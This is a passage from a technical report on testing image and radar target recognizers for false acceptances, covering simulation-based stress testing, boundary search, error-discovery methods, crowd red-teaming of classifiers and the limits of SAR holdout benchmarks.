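Adding settings is usually a bigger problem. A grid with ten values per setting has 100 scenes for two settings and a million for six. Mullins (*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, 2018) measured how much sequential search reduces this growth. The task was to trace the boundaries between regions of an artificial test function, which is harder than finding one failure.

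| Method | Tests needed, two inputs | Tests needed, three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread samples | 1,100 | 26,200 |
| Gaussian process search | 600 | 21,300 |
| Mullins's own sequential search | 500 | 12,100 |

The best method cut the number of tests by just over half, but adding a third input still multiplied the number it needed by 24. Mullins later handled 18 inputs by measuring how much each one affected the outcome and focusing on those that mattered. Testers of a recognizer could similarly drop a lighting setting that barely changes the score, though they might then miss a failure that depends on lighting at one particular angle.

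### A failure region between grid points

Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) warn in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* that scripted scenarios may miss rare failures that need a precise combination of inputs. In an invented example of such a failure, testers render the ambulance from bearings between 0° and 180°, with the camera looking down at between 0° and 60°. The recognizer's acceptance threshold is 0.78. Its score peaks at 0.90 for a bearing of 38° and a downward angle of 22°, and falls toward 0.20 along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10°. It therefore accepts the ambulance only within about 6° of the peak, or in about 1% of the views.

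A grid with a point every 15° takes 65 renders. The four points around the peak score between 0.57 and 0.63, and all others score less, so the grid test finds no false acceptances. A sequential search can start from the best grid point and try steps of 5°.

| Bearing | Downward angle | Acceptance score |
|---|---|---|
| 45° (best grid point) | 15° | 0.63 |
| 50° | 15° | 0.47 |
| 40° | 15° | 0.74 |
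| 45° | 10° | 0.47 |
| 45° | 20° | 0.74 |
| 40° | 20° | 0.87 |

Lowering the bearing and raising the downward angle both increase the score, so the search combines them and finds a false acceptance after five extra renders. It succeeds only because the score begins to rise well outside the failure region. If the standard deviation were 3° instead of 10°, the best grid point would score 0.20, the same as everywhere else, and the search would have no slope to follow.

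### Failures over a sequence of images

A drone approaching an ambulance takes many pictures, and haze or camera shake can change from one to the next. Twenty pictures with three changing conditions each give the search 60 numbers to choose, too many for a grid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents a method for such cases, with an aircraft collision avoidance system as its example. Instead of the highest score, it looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

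maximize P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t) over a_0, …, a_t, subject to s_t ∈ E

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, a_t is the disturbance the search selects at that step, and E is the set of failures. For a recognizer, a_t might be a change in haze, and E might contain the states in which the recognizer has accepted the ambulance in five pictures in a row. If one route to this failure needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another needs three independent disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each, the search ranks the second higher because its total probability is 1 in 1,000.

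The simulator must restart on command, advance one step at a time, and report the probability of each step and whether a failure has occurred. The tester needs realistic probabilities for haze and shake, but no access to the recognizer's internals. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, can then find the sequence. The program earns a reward for reaching a failure and loses some of it for unlikely disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), reinforcement learning with a deep network found likelier failures more efficiently than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of choices through random trials. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) argues that the method can find failures without simplifying the scenario.

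Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tended to find failures that no system could have avoided and kept finding the same kinds. They got a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. A search on a recognizer could have the same problems. For example, it might repeatedly move the ambulance so far away that its images match those of a personnel carrier.

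A variant in the 2018 article looks for sequences in which one system fails and another doesn't. A buyer could use it to check whether a software update introduced new false acceptances. Neither version estimates the overall probability of failure, which requires separate sampling methods.

### Strange poses of known objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. All 30 belonged to ImageNet classes that their main classifier, Inception-v3, was trained to recognize. In ordinary views, the classifier labeled 83% of the renders correctly. With each object at random positions and rotations, the median share of correct labels was 3.09%. Rotating a typical object only 8° to 10° from a correctly classified pose was enough to cause an error.

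The 3.09% figure does not estimate accuracy in use, because a random rotation is as likely to turn a bus upside down as to leave it upright. Many objects were also far from the camera, and all were on a plain background.

The study also doesn't measure false acceptance. Its objects all belonged to known classes, so rejecting them would have been an error. It therefore gives only indirect evidence about unknown objects. Across the 30 objects, random poses produced 990 of the 1,000 possible labels, and 797 of those labels appeared at least once as a wrong answer with a confidence above 70%, so turning an unknown vehicle can probably produce some known label too. But the median confidence was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for correct ones, so a threshold would reject many of the errors. A direct test would keep the renderer, use 3D models of objects outside the classifier's classes, and count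 only scores above a fixed threshold.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether the errors carried over to other networks. AlexNet mislabeled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabeled with high confidence, but this is weak evidence of carryover because AlexNet also mislabeled 99.67% of random poses of these objects. It gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10% of the time. The results for YOLOv3, an object detector, are more informative. It correctly labeled 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 got right and 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 got wrong, so many poses were hard for both.

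Retraining greatly reduced errors on the objects in the training set but did little for other objects. After AlexNet trained on strange poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error rate on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. A supplier who retrains a recognizer on failures found in testing should therefore expect a second test with different objects.

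### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help US military test ranges evaluate the decision software of unmanned vehicles. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that the ranges can run only a few live tests of these increasingly complex systems. RAPT runs many simulations first, and testers use the results to choose the live tests.

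RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. In one example, an underwater vehicle has to reach a goal and then return to a recovery point, and only an obstacle's two coordinates vary. Moving the obstacle slightly can determine whether the vehicle reaches both points or only one.

1. The tester lists the settings to vary, their ranges and the outcomes to record.
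2. RAPT runs a first set of simulations spread across the ranges and fits a model to the outcomes. The 2017 version used a Gaussian process.
3. It chooses new scenarios where the model predicts a steep change in outcome or is very uncertain, runs them and updates the model.
4. It groups the finished scenarios by outcome and pairs close neighbors that ended differently.

A boundary search on a target recognizer might find two nearly identical views of an ambulance, one rejected and one accepted. Their difference would suggest what the recognizer is reacting to. The search may miss the highest score, which can lie deep inside the accepted region, but it shows how far that region extends. A buyer may learn more from the region's extent, because a wide range of accepted views is usually more dangerous than one view with an extreme score.

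The Navy's undersea test center at Keyport, Washington, hosted a field trial in November 2017. About 123,000 simulations had finished, but there was time for only 24 runs on the water. Mullins describes the results for five pairs of scenarios, each chosen to show a different change in the vehicle's behavior.

| Behavior tested | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Enters a forbidden area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
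| Gives up on a waypoint beside a forbidden area | Predicted change occurred, but the rest of the route differed |
| Cuts its survey short to transmit on time | Predicted change occurred only after testers moved the two scenarios further apart |
| Resumes its survey after transmitting | Predicted change occurred only after testers adjusted the starting battery level, and the vehicle still turned back earlier than predicted |
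| Transmits before surveying | Matched the simulation, but bad weather prevented repeat runs |

The mismatches arose because the simulator's tidal data bore almost no relation to the real currents and the vehicle's speed differed from its simulated speed. Both errors shifted the boundaries. The team had partly anticipated this by running another 2,000 simulations around each chosen scenario, which showed that several were closer to a change in behavior than they had seemed.

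Mullins writes that this was the first study to use search-based testing to design field tests, and that the software stayed in use at Keyport. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists RAPT among its tools for boundary testing. It advises testers to use such searches to decide where to test in the real world, but warns that the simulations must be representative enough.

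### Confirming a simulated failure

At Keyport, three of the five predicted changes appeared without adjustment, and all five appeared with it. With only five cases, the true rate without adjustment could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The team had also picked behaviors it expected to reproduce well, so a random selection might have done worse.

The trial provides even less evidence about recognizers. The vehicle had no real sonar for detecting obstacles, so its software responded to simulated sonar even on the water. The trial therefore compared simulated motion with real motion. It did not test the main question for a recognizer, which is whether a real sensor image gets the same score as a simulated one.

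Alcorn and colleagues matched 56 renders to real photographs of the same kinds of object in the same poses, and the classifier gave both images the same top label 71% of the time. They also collected 150 photographs that the classifier had mislabeled and reproduced them in the renderer. The classifier mislabeled 98.3% of the renders based on photographs with unusual views, but correctly labeled about 45% of those based on ordinary-looking photographs. This second test measures how often real failures reappear in simulation. A buyer needs to know how often simulated failures reappear in reality, and that share could be much lower because a search may exploit flaws in the renderer.

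To measure that share, testers can photograph a real object that stands in for the simulated one, ideally a vehicle of exactly the same type. If they have to use a similar vehicle or a full-size model, a false acceptance shows only that the recognizer accepts the stand-in.

One photograph at the predicted setting can miss a real failure. In the two-setting example, suppose the real peak lies at a bearing of 46° instead of the simulated 38°. A photograph taken at 38° would score 0.71, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the failure was an artefact of the simulation. They would find the real peak if they took 25 photographs, at five bearings and five downward angles spaced 5° apart around the predicted peak.

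Testers should also photograph views that the recognizer rejects in simulation, because if it accepts those photographs, its problem is broader than the simulation showed. They should then record the actual angles, distance and light, and render the scene again with these values. If the new render scores 0.85 and the photograph 0.40, the simulator is missing something that affects the recognizer's score, and the other inputs found with it are doubtful too.

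Before the field trial, testers should group near-duplicate simulated failures, then randomly choose which of the distinct failures to check. If the trial confirms 12 of 20, they can estimate that it would confirm about 60% of all the distinct failures from that search, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If they choose the 20 most plausible cases instead, the result applies only to those 20.

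## Finding failures among real objects

A failure found in a simulator needs a field trial, because a real sensor might not record the object in the same way. Testers can avoid this doubt by searching photographs already taken by real sensors. A drone program may hold millions of unlabeled frames, and the recognizer can score them all without human help. But a person has to look at each frame to establish what it shows, so testers aim to find as many false acceptances as possible with a fixed number of labels. They can also ask people to bring in photographs that they expect the recognizer to get wrong.

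### Guided exploration

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, introduced the first algorithm for this kind of search. Their "unknown unknowns" are predictions that a model makes with high confidence and gets wrong. The tester picks a critical class, for which a false label is costly, and keeps only the inputs that the model assigns to it with a confidence above a threshold. For a target recognizer, these could be all the frames accepted as a missile launcher. An expert then labels a limited number of them. Each label earns

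(1 if the image shows something else, otherwise 0) − γ · cost of the label

where γ sets how much the cost counts. The search tries to maximize the total.

The method assumes that errors occur in clusters. In the main example, a classifier was trained on black dogs and cats of other colors, so it relied on color and labeled white dogs as cats. Finding one mislabeled white dog is a good reason to check the other white dogs.

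1. Sort the images into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. Label one random image from each group.
3. Take each further image from the group with the highest sum of two numbers, its average return so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for groups with few labels.
4. Give older results less weight as a group runs out of images, because each removal changes the share of errors left in it.

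With a budget of 20% of the images, the search often picked white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and much less often white cats, which resembled the training data. On the cat and dog images, it scored higher than random selection or picking the least confident predictions. It also beat two methods that picked the images least like the training data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can beat blind search if the available features don't distinguish the errors from the correct predictions. If a red cross is the only visible difference between an ambulance and a personnel carrier, and the grouping ignores small markings, the ambulances will be spread among the carriers and the search will have no cluster of ambulances to find.

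### Adversarial distance

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, developed a different way to choose images at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They argue that earlier searches took credit for errors that nobody should find surprising. If a model's confidence is accurate, 30% of its predictions at 70% confidence will be wrong. They therefore measure a search by its standardized discovery ratio:

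errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the labeled images

Fifty predictions at 90% confidence should include five errors, so a search that finds ten among them has a ratio of 2.

The method uses pixel changes to choose which images to label, but the errors it reports are all in unaltered photographs.

1. Run the classifier on the pool and keep the images that it assigns to the critical class with more than 65% confidence.
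2. For each image, find a small change that gives it a different label. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered version that already has a different label, then takes random steps back toward the original while the label stays different. It needs only the predicted labels.
3. Compute the average change per pixel.
4. Fit a smooth curve that gives the typical change at each level of confidence.
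5. Subtract the typical change from the actual one. The result is the adversarial distance.
6. Ask the expert to label the images with the lowest distances first.

Suppose the classifier is 90% confident about two images, and images at that confidence typically need a change of four gray levels. If the first image needs a change of one level and the second a change of six, their distances are −3 and +2, so the expert sees the first image sooner. Bennette and colleagues think a low distance indicates conflicting evidence in the image. In one picture, the classifier labeled a dog as a cat and seemed to focus on a light-colored hand. After a small change to the picture, it seemed to focus on the dog's dark nose instead and gave the right label.

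They tested the method on images of cats and dogs, faces, and shoes, using 1,000 random pools of 2,000 images for each dataset and a budget of 50 labels. On cats and dogs, the method had found four times as many errors as the confidences implied after 20 labels, and more than twice as many after 50. Random sampling and the searches by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Bansal and Weld found about as many errors as implied. Adversarial distance had the highest ratio of found to implied errors on all three datasets.

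It found fewer errors than either Bansal and Weld's search or labeling the least confident predictions, because less confident predictions are wrong more often. For a recognizer with a fixed threshold, a false acceptance just above the threshold does as much damage as one at 0.99 confidence, so a buyer should also ask for the total number of errors found. The confident errors still matter because raising the threshold slightly won't remove them.

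*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, a follow-up by Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), extends the method to data other than images. The extended method trains a neural network to imitate the black-box classifier, then follows the imitation's gradient until the real classifier's output changes. With 50 labels from pools of 250, the ratio was about 1 on a text dataset where the classifier was hardly overconfident, and about 2 on speech sounds. It was highest on yeast proteins, where every search had a ratio above 1. These datasets had at most ten features, and Bennette and colleagues expect the imitation to work less well with more features.

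All these experiments looked for confusion between two known classes. To look for false acceptances, testers would measure the smallest change that makes the recognizer reject or relabel the image. The method may work less well for this purpose. The classifier in the experiments had learned what a dog's nose looks like, but a recognizer that was never trained on ambulances may have learned nothing that distinguishes one from a personnel carrier. The ratio would also need to change, because a model's confidence doesn't predict how many unknown objects the pool contains. Testers could instead compare the search results with a random sample of accepted frames that have similar scores.

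### Paying people to beat the machine

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. They tested two classifiers that advertisers could use to keep their ads off offensive pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Checking random pages for missed hate speech is very inefficient because fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier catches about 95% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed.

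Workers earned one cent for every five pages submitted, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with little confidence. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page really contained.

At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the task in two, one for each kind of error, which let the system reject irrelevant submissions immediately.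 A buyer who pays for false acceptances should likewise set a separate task for each important class, or most of those submitted may be for whichever class makes them easiest to find.

The adult-content classifier misclassified more than 25% of the submissions, and the hate-speech classifier misclassified 27%. Reviewers who checked a random sample, spread evenly over the range of confidence scores, found errors in 16% of pages for the first classifier and 9% for the second. The comparison slightly favors the workers, because they could see the classifier's answer and drop a page before submitting it. But the errors they found were also more serious. The classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of them, while most errors in the random sample were borderline cases.

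A new model trained on some of the errors that the workers found could classify the rest well, so these errors had common patterns. The model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample's errors did poorly on the ones the workers found. A buyer who relies on only one of these methods will probably miss the kind of error that the other finds.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines human and algorithmic search. The method approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules and asks workers to find a counterexample to one. An algorithm like the one used by Lakkaraju and colleagues picks the most promising rules. On three datasets, the combined search was more efficient than earlier methods. For a vehicle recognizer, a rule might be "eight wheels and a sloped front means personnel carrier",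 and an engineer might think of an amphibious rescue truck as a counterexample.

### A red team with nine million photographs

Google researchers ran a more recent exercise, CATS4ML, for four months. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results. Participants searched an existing collection of about nine million photographs with mostly machine-made labels. They submitted images where they thought the machine was wrong about one of 23 labels, such as "bird", "canoe" or "firefighter". Ten people submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and distinct.

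Nineteen paid raters then judged whether each label applied. Another 14 judged most of the pairs again after seeing a machine's answer. Under a two-thirds agreement standard, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous. Of the 6,564 clear pairs, 72.8% fooled at least one of six image classifiers built between 2015 and 2022, and 10.8% fooled all six. Raters cited visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird, for 55% of the pairs that fooled all six.

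These figures include missed objects as well as false labels. The label was clearly wrong for only 2,264 pairs, so at most that many could be equivalent to false acceptances. Organizers of a military exercise should ask specifically for false acceptances.

The results also support keeping judges blind to the machine's answer. The verdict changed between the two rounds on 35.8% of the pairs judged twice, usually between clear and ambiguous. Each round used different raters, so seeing the machine's answer may not explain all the changes. But if a contract depends on the count, the buyer should keep the wording of the question from affecting it.

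### Filtering a pool against one model

Researchers can also turn a pool search into a reusable test set, a method called adversarial filtering. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the best-known example for unknown objects, ImageNet-O, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They took a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and removed the 1,000 that standard classifiers learn. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those 1,000 classes. Graduate students then spent months choosing clear pictures by hand, which left 2,000 images.

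The images were hard for other networks too. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 16.7% for random guessing on this test and 100% for perfect detection. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, the larger ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and a vision transformer called DeiT-base scored 24.8%.

But the test is unfair to ResNet-50, because the researchers chose images that it got wrong. Suppose recognizers A and B each accept 5% of 10,000 images of unknown objects, and their errors are independent. If testers keep only the 500 images that A accepts, A fails on all of them and B on about 25. B looks 20 times better, although the two are equally good. Real networks share many errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it always makes the model used as the filter look worse than it is.

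A buyer comparing two suppliers should therefore filter the pool with models that neither supplier sells, or search separately against each product with the same number of labels. The buyer also has to keep the images secret. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger collection its images came from.

### Known objects among the "unknowns"

Sets of supposedly unknown images often contain known objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen sets that researchers use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. The table gives a selection of the results.

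| Test set | Images containing a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy ImageNet part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard ImageNet part | 41.6% |
| The 360 categories used by Bendale and Boult | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |

Some classes overlapped in meaning, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images had a known object in the background. One picture of a flying fox, an unknown class, also showed oranges, a known class. A strong vision transformer recognized the oranges, and the test counted a false acceptance. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for the test to count a correct rejection.

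Known objects in a test set meant to contain only unknown ones make every recognizer look worse, and they tend to lower the measured performance of the better recognizers most. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from the Species sample, the vision transformer's false acceptance rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with maximum softmax as the score and by 33.2 points with the stronger Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false acceptances on Species were images that contained known objects.

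They built a cleaner set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of which known objects to look for, and discarded any doubtful case. This probably removed some of the hardest images, but it means that when a classifier accepts a NINCO image as known, it has very likely made a real error.

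NINCO also reveals failures that an average would hide. The best detector in the study accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, often as bagels. Fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions, since a network trained on both classes identified 92% of the fur seals correctly.

Researchers still use both NINCO and ImageNet-O. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes them alongside a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

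### Choosing between pools and people

Searching a pool and asking people to find failures can require similar numbers of labels. A pool search with a discovery ratio of 2, on predictions with 90% confidence, finds one error for every five labels. In *Beat the Machine*, judges confirmed about one error for every four submissions. But the human search also involved paying the people who found the pages, and the one-in-four figure excludes their abandoned attempts. Judging can be the largest cost. CATS4ML collected more than 300,000 ratings, or about 65 for each clear pair that fooled at least one model. A buyer who isn't studying disagreement would need far fewer.

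Vehicle experts cost more than ordinary raters, so labeling from records can save a lot of money. If the pool comes from a test range that logs every vehicle's position, testers can look up most of the labels. Old drone footage has no such log, and experts may be unable to identify a vehicle that covers only a few pixels.

An archive from the fielded sensor is among the most realistic sources of test images, because the sensor recorded every image in it. Online photographs usually come from ordinary cameras at close range, and few show what a thermal imager would record. Testers should treat a false acceptance on one of these photographs as a lead to check by imaging the same type of object with the fielded sensor.

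An archive is limited to what the sensor has already passed over. If an object appears in one frame in 100,000, a pool of 50,000 independent frames has about a 61% chance of containing none. An archive of training flights may hold no enemy decoys, in which case no method of choosing which frames to label would find one. People can suggest objects that no sensor has recorded, so a buyer could ask engineers and former vehicle crews for likely lookalikes, photograph the best suggestions with the fielded sensor, and use the remaining labels on the archive.

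## Results on radar target recognizers

Most open research on recognizing military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. Researchers have tested some radar recognizers on vehicle types held out as unknowns and have attacked recognizers in other experiments. They have rarely combined the two by searching for unknown vehicles that a recognizer accepts as known.

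A SAR sensor sends out radio pulses as it flies past a scene and records the echoes. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) explains that the sensor combines echoes from many points along its path to get the sharpness of a much larger antenna. A pixel is bright if that spot in the scene returns a strong echo. Much of a vehicle's echo comes from a few corners and plates angled to reflect the pulses back to the sensor, so turning the vehicle a few degrees can make some bright spots vanish and others appear.

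The depression angle, how far below the horizontal the radar looks, also changes the image. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 meters tall casts a radar shadow 9.3 meters long at a depression angle of 15°, but only 1.4 meters long at 60°. The radar places echoes by their distance, so the top of the vehicle appears shifted toward the sensor. This shift, called layover, grows from 0.7 to 4.3 meters between the same two angles. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), moving parts and speckle, a grainy noise, also change an image without changing the vehicle's class.

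### Three datasets with few vehicle types

The standard public MSTAR dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory collected in the 1990s, contains images of ten military vehicle types. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition still rely on it. In its standard test, networks train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°, with accuracy near 99%.

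MSTAR provides far fewer unknown vehicles than unknown images. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) lists a single vehicle, with one serial number, for each type in the standard subset. All 273 test images of the T-62, for example, show the same tank. A tester who holds out three types gets only three unknown vehicles, shown in between about 590 and 820 images.

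SAMPLE pairs real images of ten types from the wider MSTAR collection with careful simulations of the same views. Five of the ten, including the M1 and M60 tanks, are not in MSTAR's standard set, so the two datasets together cover 15 types. Testers can also use the pairs to check whether a recognizer scores simulated and real images alike.

ATRNet-STAR, from China's National University of Defense Technology, contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, mostly cars and trucks, recorded in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 distinct images.

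Forty vehicle types allow a much more varied holdout test than ten. But testers can't simply use images of these vehicles as unknowns for a recognizer trained on MSTAR. The images have at least twice the resolution and come from a different radar, so the recognizer might reject them because of those differences rather than because of the vehicles.

### Adversarial outlier exposure

Adversarial outlier exposure (AdvOE), a training method, is the closest that radar researchers have come to a worst-case search over unknowns. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*. AdvOE adds a large, varied set of unlabeled images of unknowns to the training data. The network learns robust features of the known vehicles and learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given a perturbed image of an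 unknown. This makes AdvOE a radar counterpart of RATIO and ALOE.

On SAMPLE, AdvOE nearly doubled the baseline's detection of unknowns in key settings. It also did well when all the training images were simulated, which is useful to a military that can't image a foreign vehicle with its own radar.

AdvOE runs its search during training. The researchers tested the finished network on fixed sets of unknowns, including vehicle types held out of SAMPLE, so the results don't establish how the network would fare against a new search. Inkawhich's doctoral dissertation, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), includes this work and examines how detection depends on which class is held out and on how closely the unknowns resemble the known vehicles. Other radar studies show how large both effects can be.

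### The choice of held-out class

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five MSTAR types and used the other five as unknowns. The known types were a howitzer, a scout car and three troop carriers, and the unknowns were two tanks, a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun. Maximum softmax separated the two groups fairly well.

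Lee and Kim then swapped the known and unknown vehicles. The scores of the two groups now overlapped much more, although the best threshold barely changed. A supplier could have run either version and called it the MSTAR holdout test. Both versions also overstate how well the recognizer would perform in the field, because Lee and Kim chose each threshold using the unknown test images, which nobody can do for a fielded system.

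Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, measured the same effect with ships. They held out cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers in turn, using images from two satellite datasets and features from six pretrained models. They compared four scores, including maximum softmax and the distance from the nearest known class in feature space. The table gives the highest AUROC among the six models.

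| Ship type held out | FUSARShip, best score | FUSARShip, maximum softmax | OpenSARShip, best score | OpenSARShip, maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 62.9% | 62.9% | 57.9% | 45.8% |
| Fishing | 66.3% | 42.1% | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| Tanker | 87.9% | 42.5% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

Tankers were the easiest unknown ships to detect in one dataset and nearly the hardest in the other, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the type of ship alone. FUSARShip's images are also about 13 times sharper than the other dataset's. High accuracy on known ships didn't ensure that unknown ones could be detected. With cargo ships held out of FUSARShip, the most accurate classifier correctly classified 97% of the remaining ships, but no combination of model and score got above 63% at detecting the cargo ships. These figures are probably optimistic, because each is the best of several results on the same test.

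A buyer can remove some of the supplier's freedom to choose which vehicle types to hold out by asking for results on every combination. There are only 120 ways to hold out three of ten types, so the supplier could train a small network for each and report the worst result as well as the average. This would be a crude worst-case search over classes. However, each network would be trained without three of the types that the fielded recognizer must know, so the exercise would test the supplier's training method. The buyer would still need new vehicles to test the product itself.

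### How similar the unknowns are

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) compares six kinds of unknown, from real military vehicles to random noise. Inkawhich trained the recognizer on only a few images of each of seven MSTAR types, with and without ordinary outlier exposure. Ordinary outlier exposure uses the same even-probability target as AdvOE but doesn't perturb the images. The table gives AUROC with 25 training images per type.

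| Unknowns | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The other three MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

With outlier exposure, the same recognizer scores 84% when tested on held-out vehicles and 99.5% when tested on noise. The gap is wider with a single training image per type, at 56.0% for vehicles and 98.5% for noise. With ordinary training, however, the network is usually more confident about noise than about real vehicles. Inkawhich doesn't explain this, but it resembles the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues studied on inputs far from the training data.

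The 84% is an average over 250 runs, each with three randomly chosen types held out. Random selection is fairer than letting a supplier choose the types, but the average hides differences between one choice and another, like the one Lee and Kim found.

The training unknowns were about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, 90% of them of ships. They greatly improved results on noise and digits but added only 2.3 points for the held-out military vehicles, the unknowns that a buyer would care most about. *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* (Sisti and Bennette, 2022) compares ways of obtaining unknowns for training and makes recommendations for radar, but it doesn't search for unknowns that a finished recognizer accepts. The dissertation also describes collecting unknowns where the system is deployed, and a small number of these samples was enough to improve detection quickly.

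Some tests of unusual radar inputs don't involve unknown vehicles. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses MSTAR and SAMPLE images as its familiar data. Its outliers include two known vehicle types seen from a higher angle and 7,200 images of random noise. The researchers chose these inputs in advance instead of searching for them. A recognizer should accept the known vehicles if it can, so rejecting many of them would be a fault.

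### Recognizing the field instead of the vehicle

The recognizer in Inkawhich's test was about ten points worse at rejecting simulated vehicles on grass than on roads. MSTAR's vehicles also stood on grass, so the recognizer was probably rejecting some of the simulated vehicles on roads because of the road.

Shaya's experiments support this explanation. Shaya trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the central 96 by 96 pixels blanked out, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. Pretraining on radar images made the problem worse. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 of them, reached 79.2% on the MSTAR frames.

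The background stops helping when the scene changes. A network trained on ATRNet-STAR's two simple scenes and tested on the three cluttered ones correctly identified 22.8% of the vehicles. Training and testing it on the vehicles alone raised the figure to 30.8%.

Shaya tested only known vehicles, but the result also casts doubt on holdout scores. If the ground around a vehicle reveals which known type it is, it may also reveal that a vehicle is not a known type. A good MSTAR holdout score could then partly measure how well the network recognizes the ground, and the network might accept an unknown vehicle if the ground around it resembles that in a known vehicle's images. Testers could check this by blanking out the vehicles in both the known and the held-out images and recomputing AUROC. If it stays high, the background is enough to separate the known vehicles from the held-out ones.

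### Gaps in viewing angle

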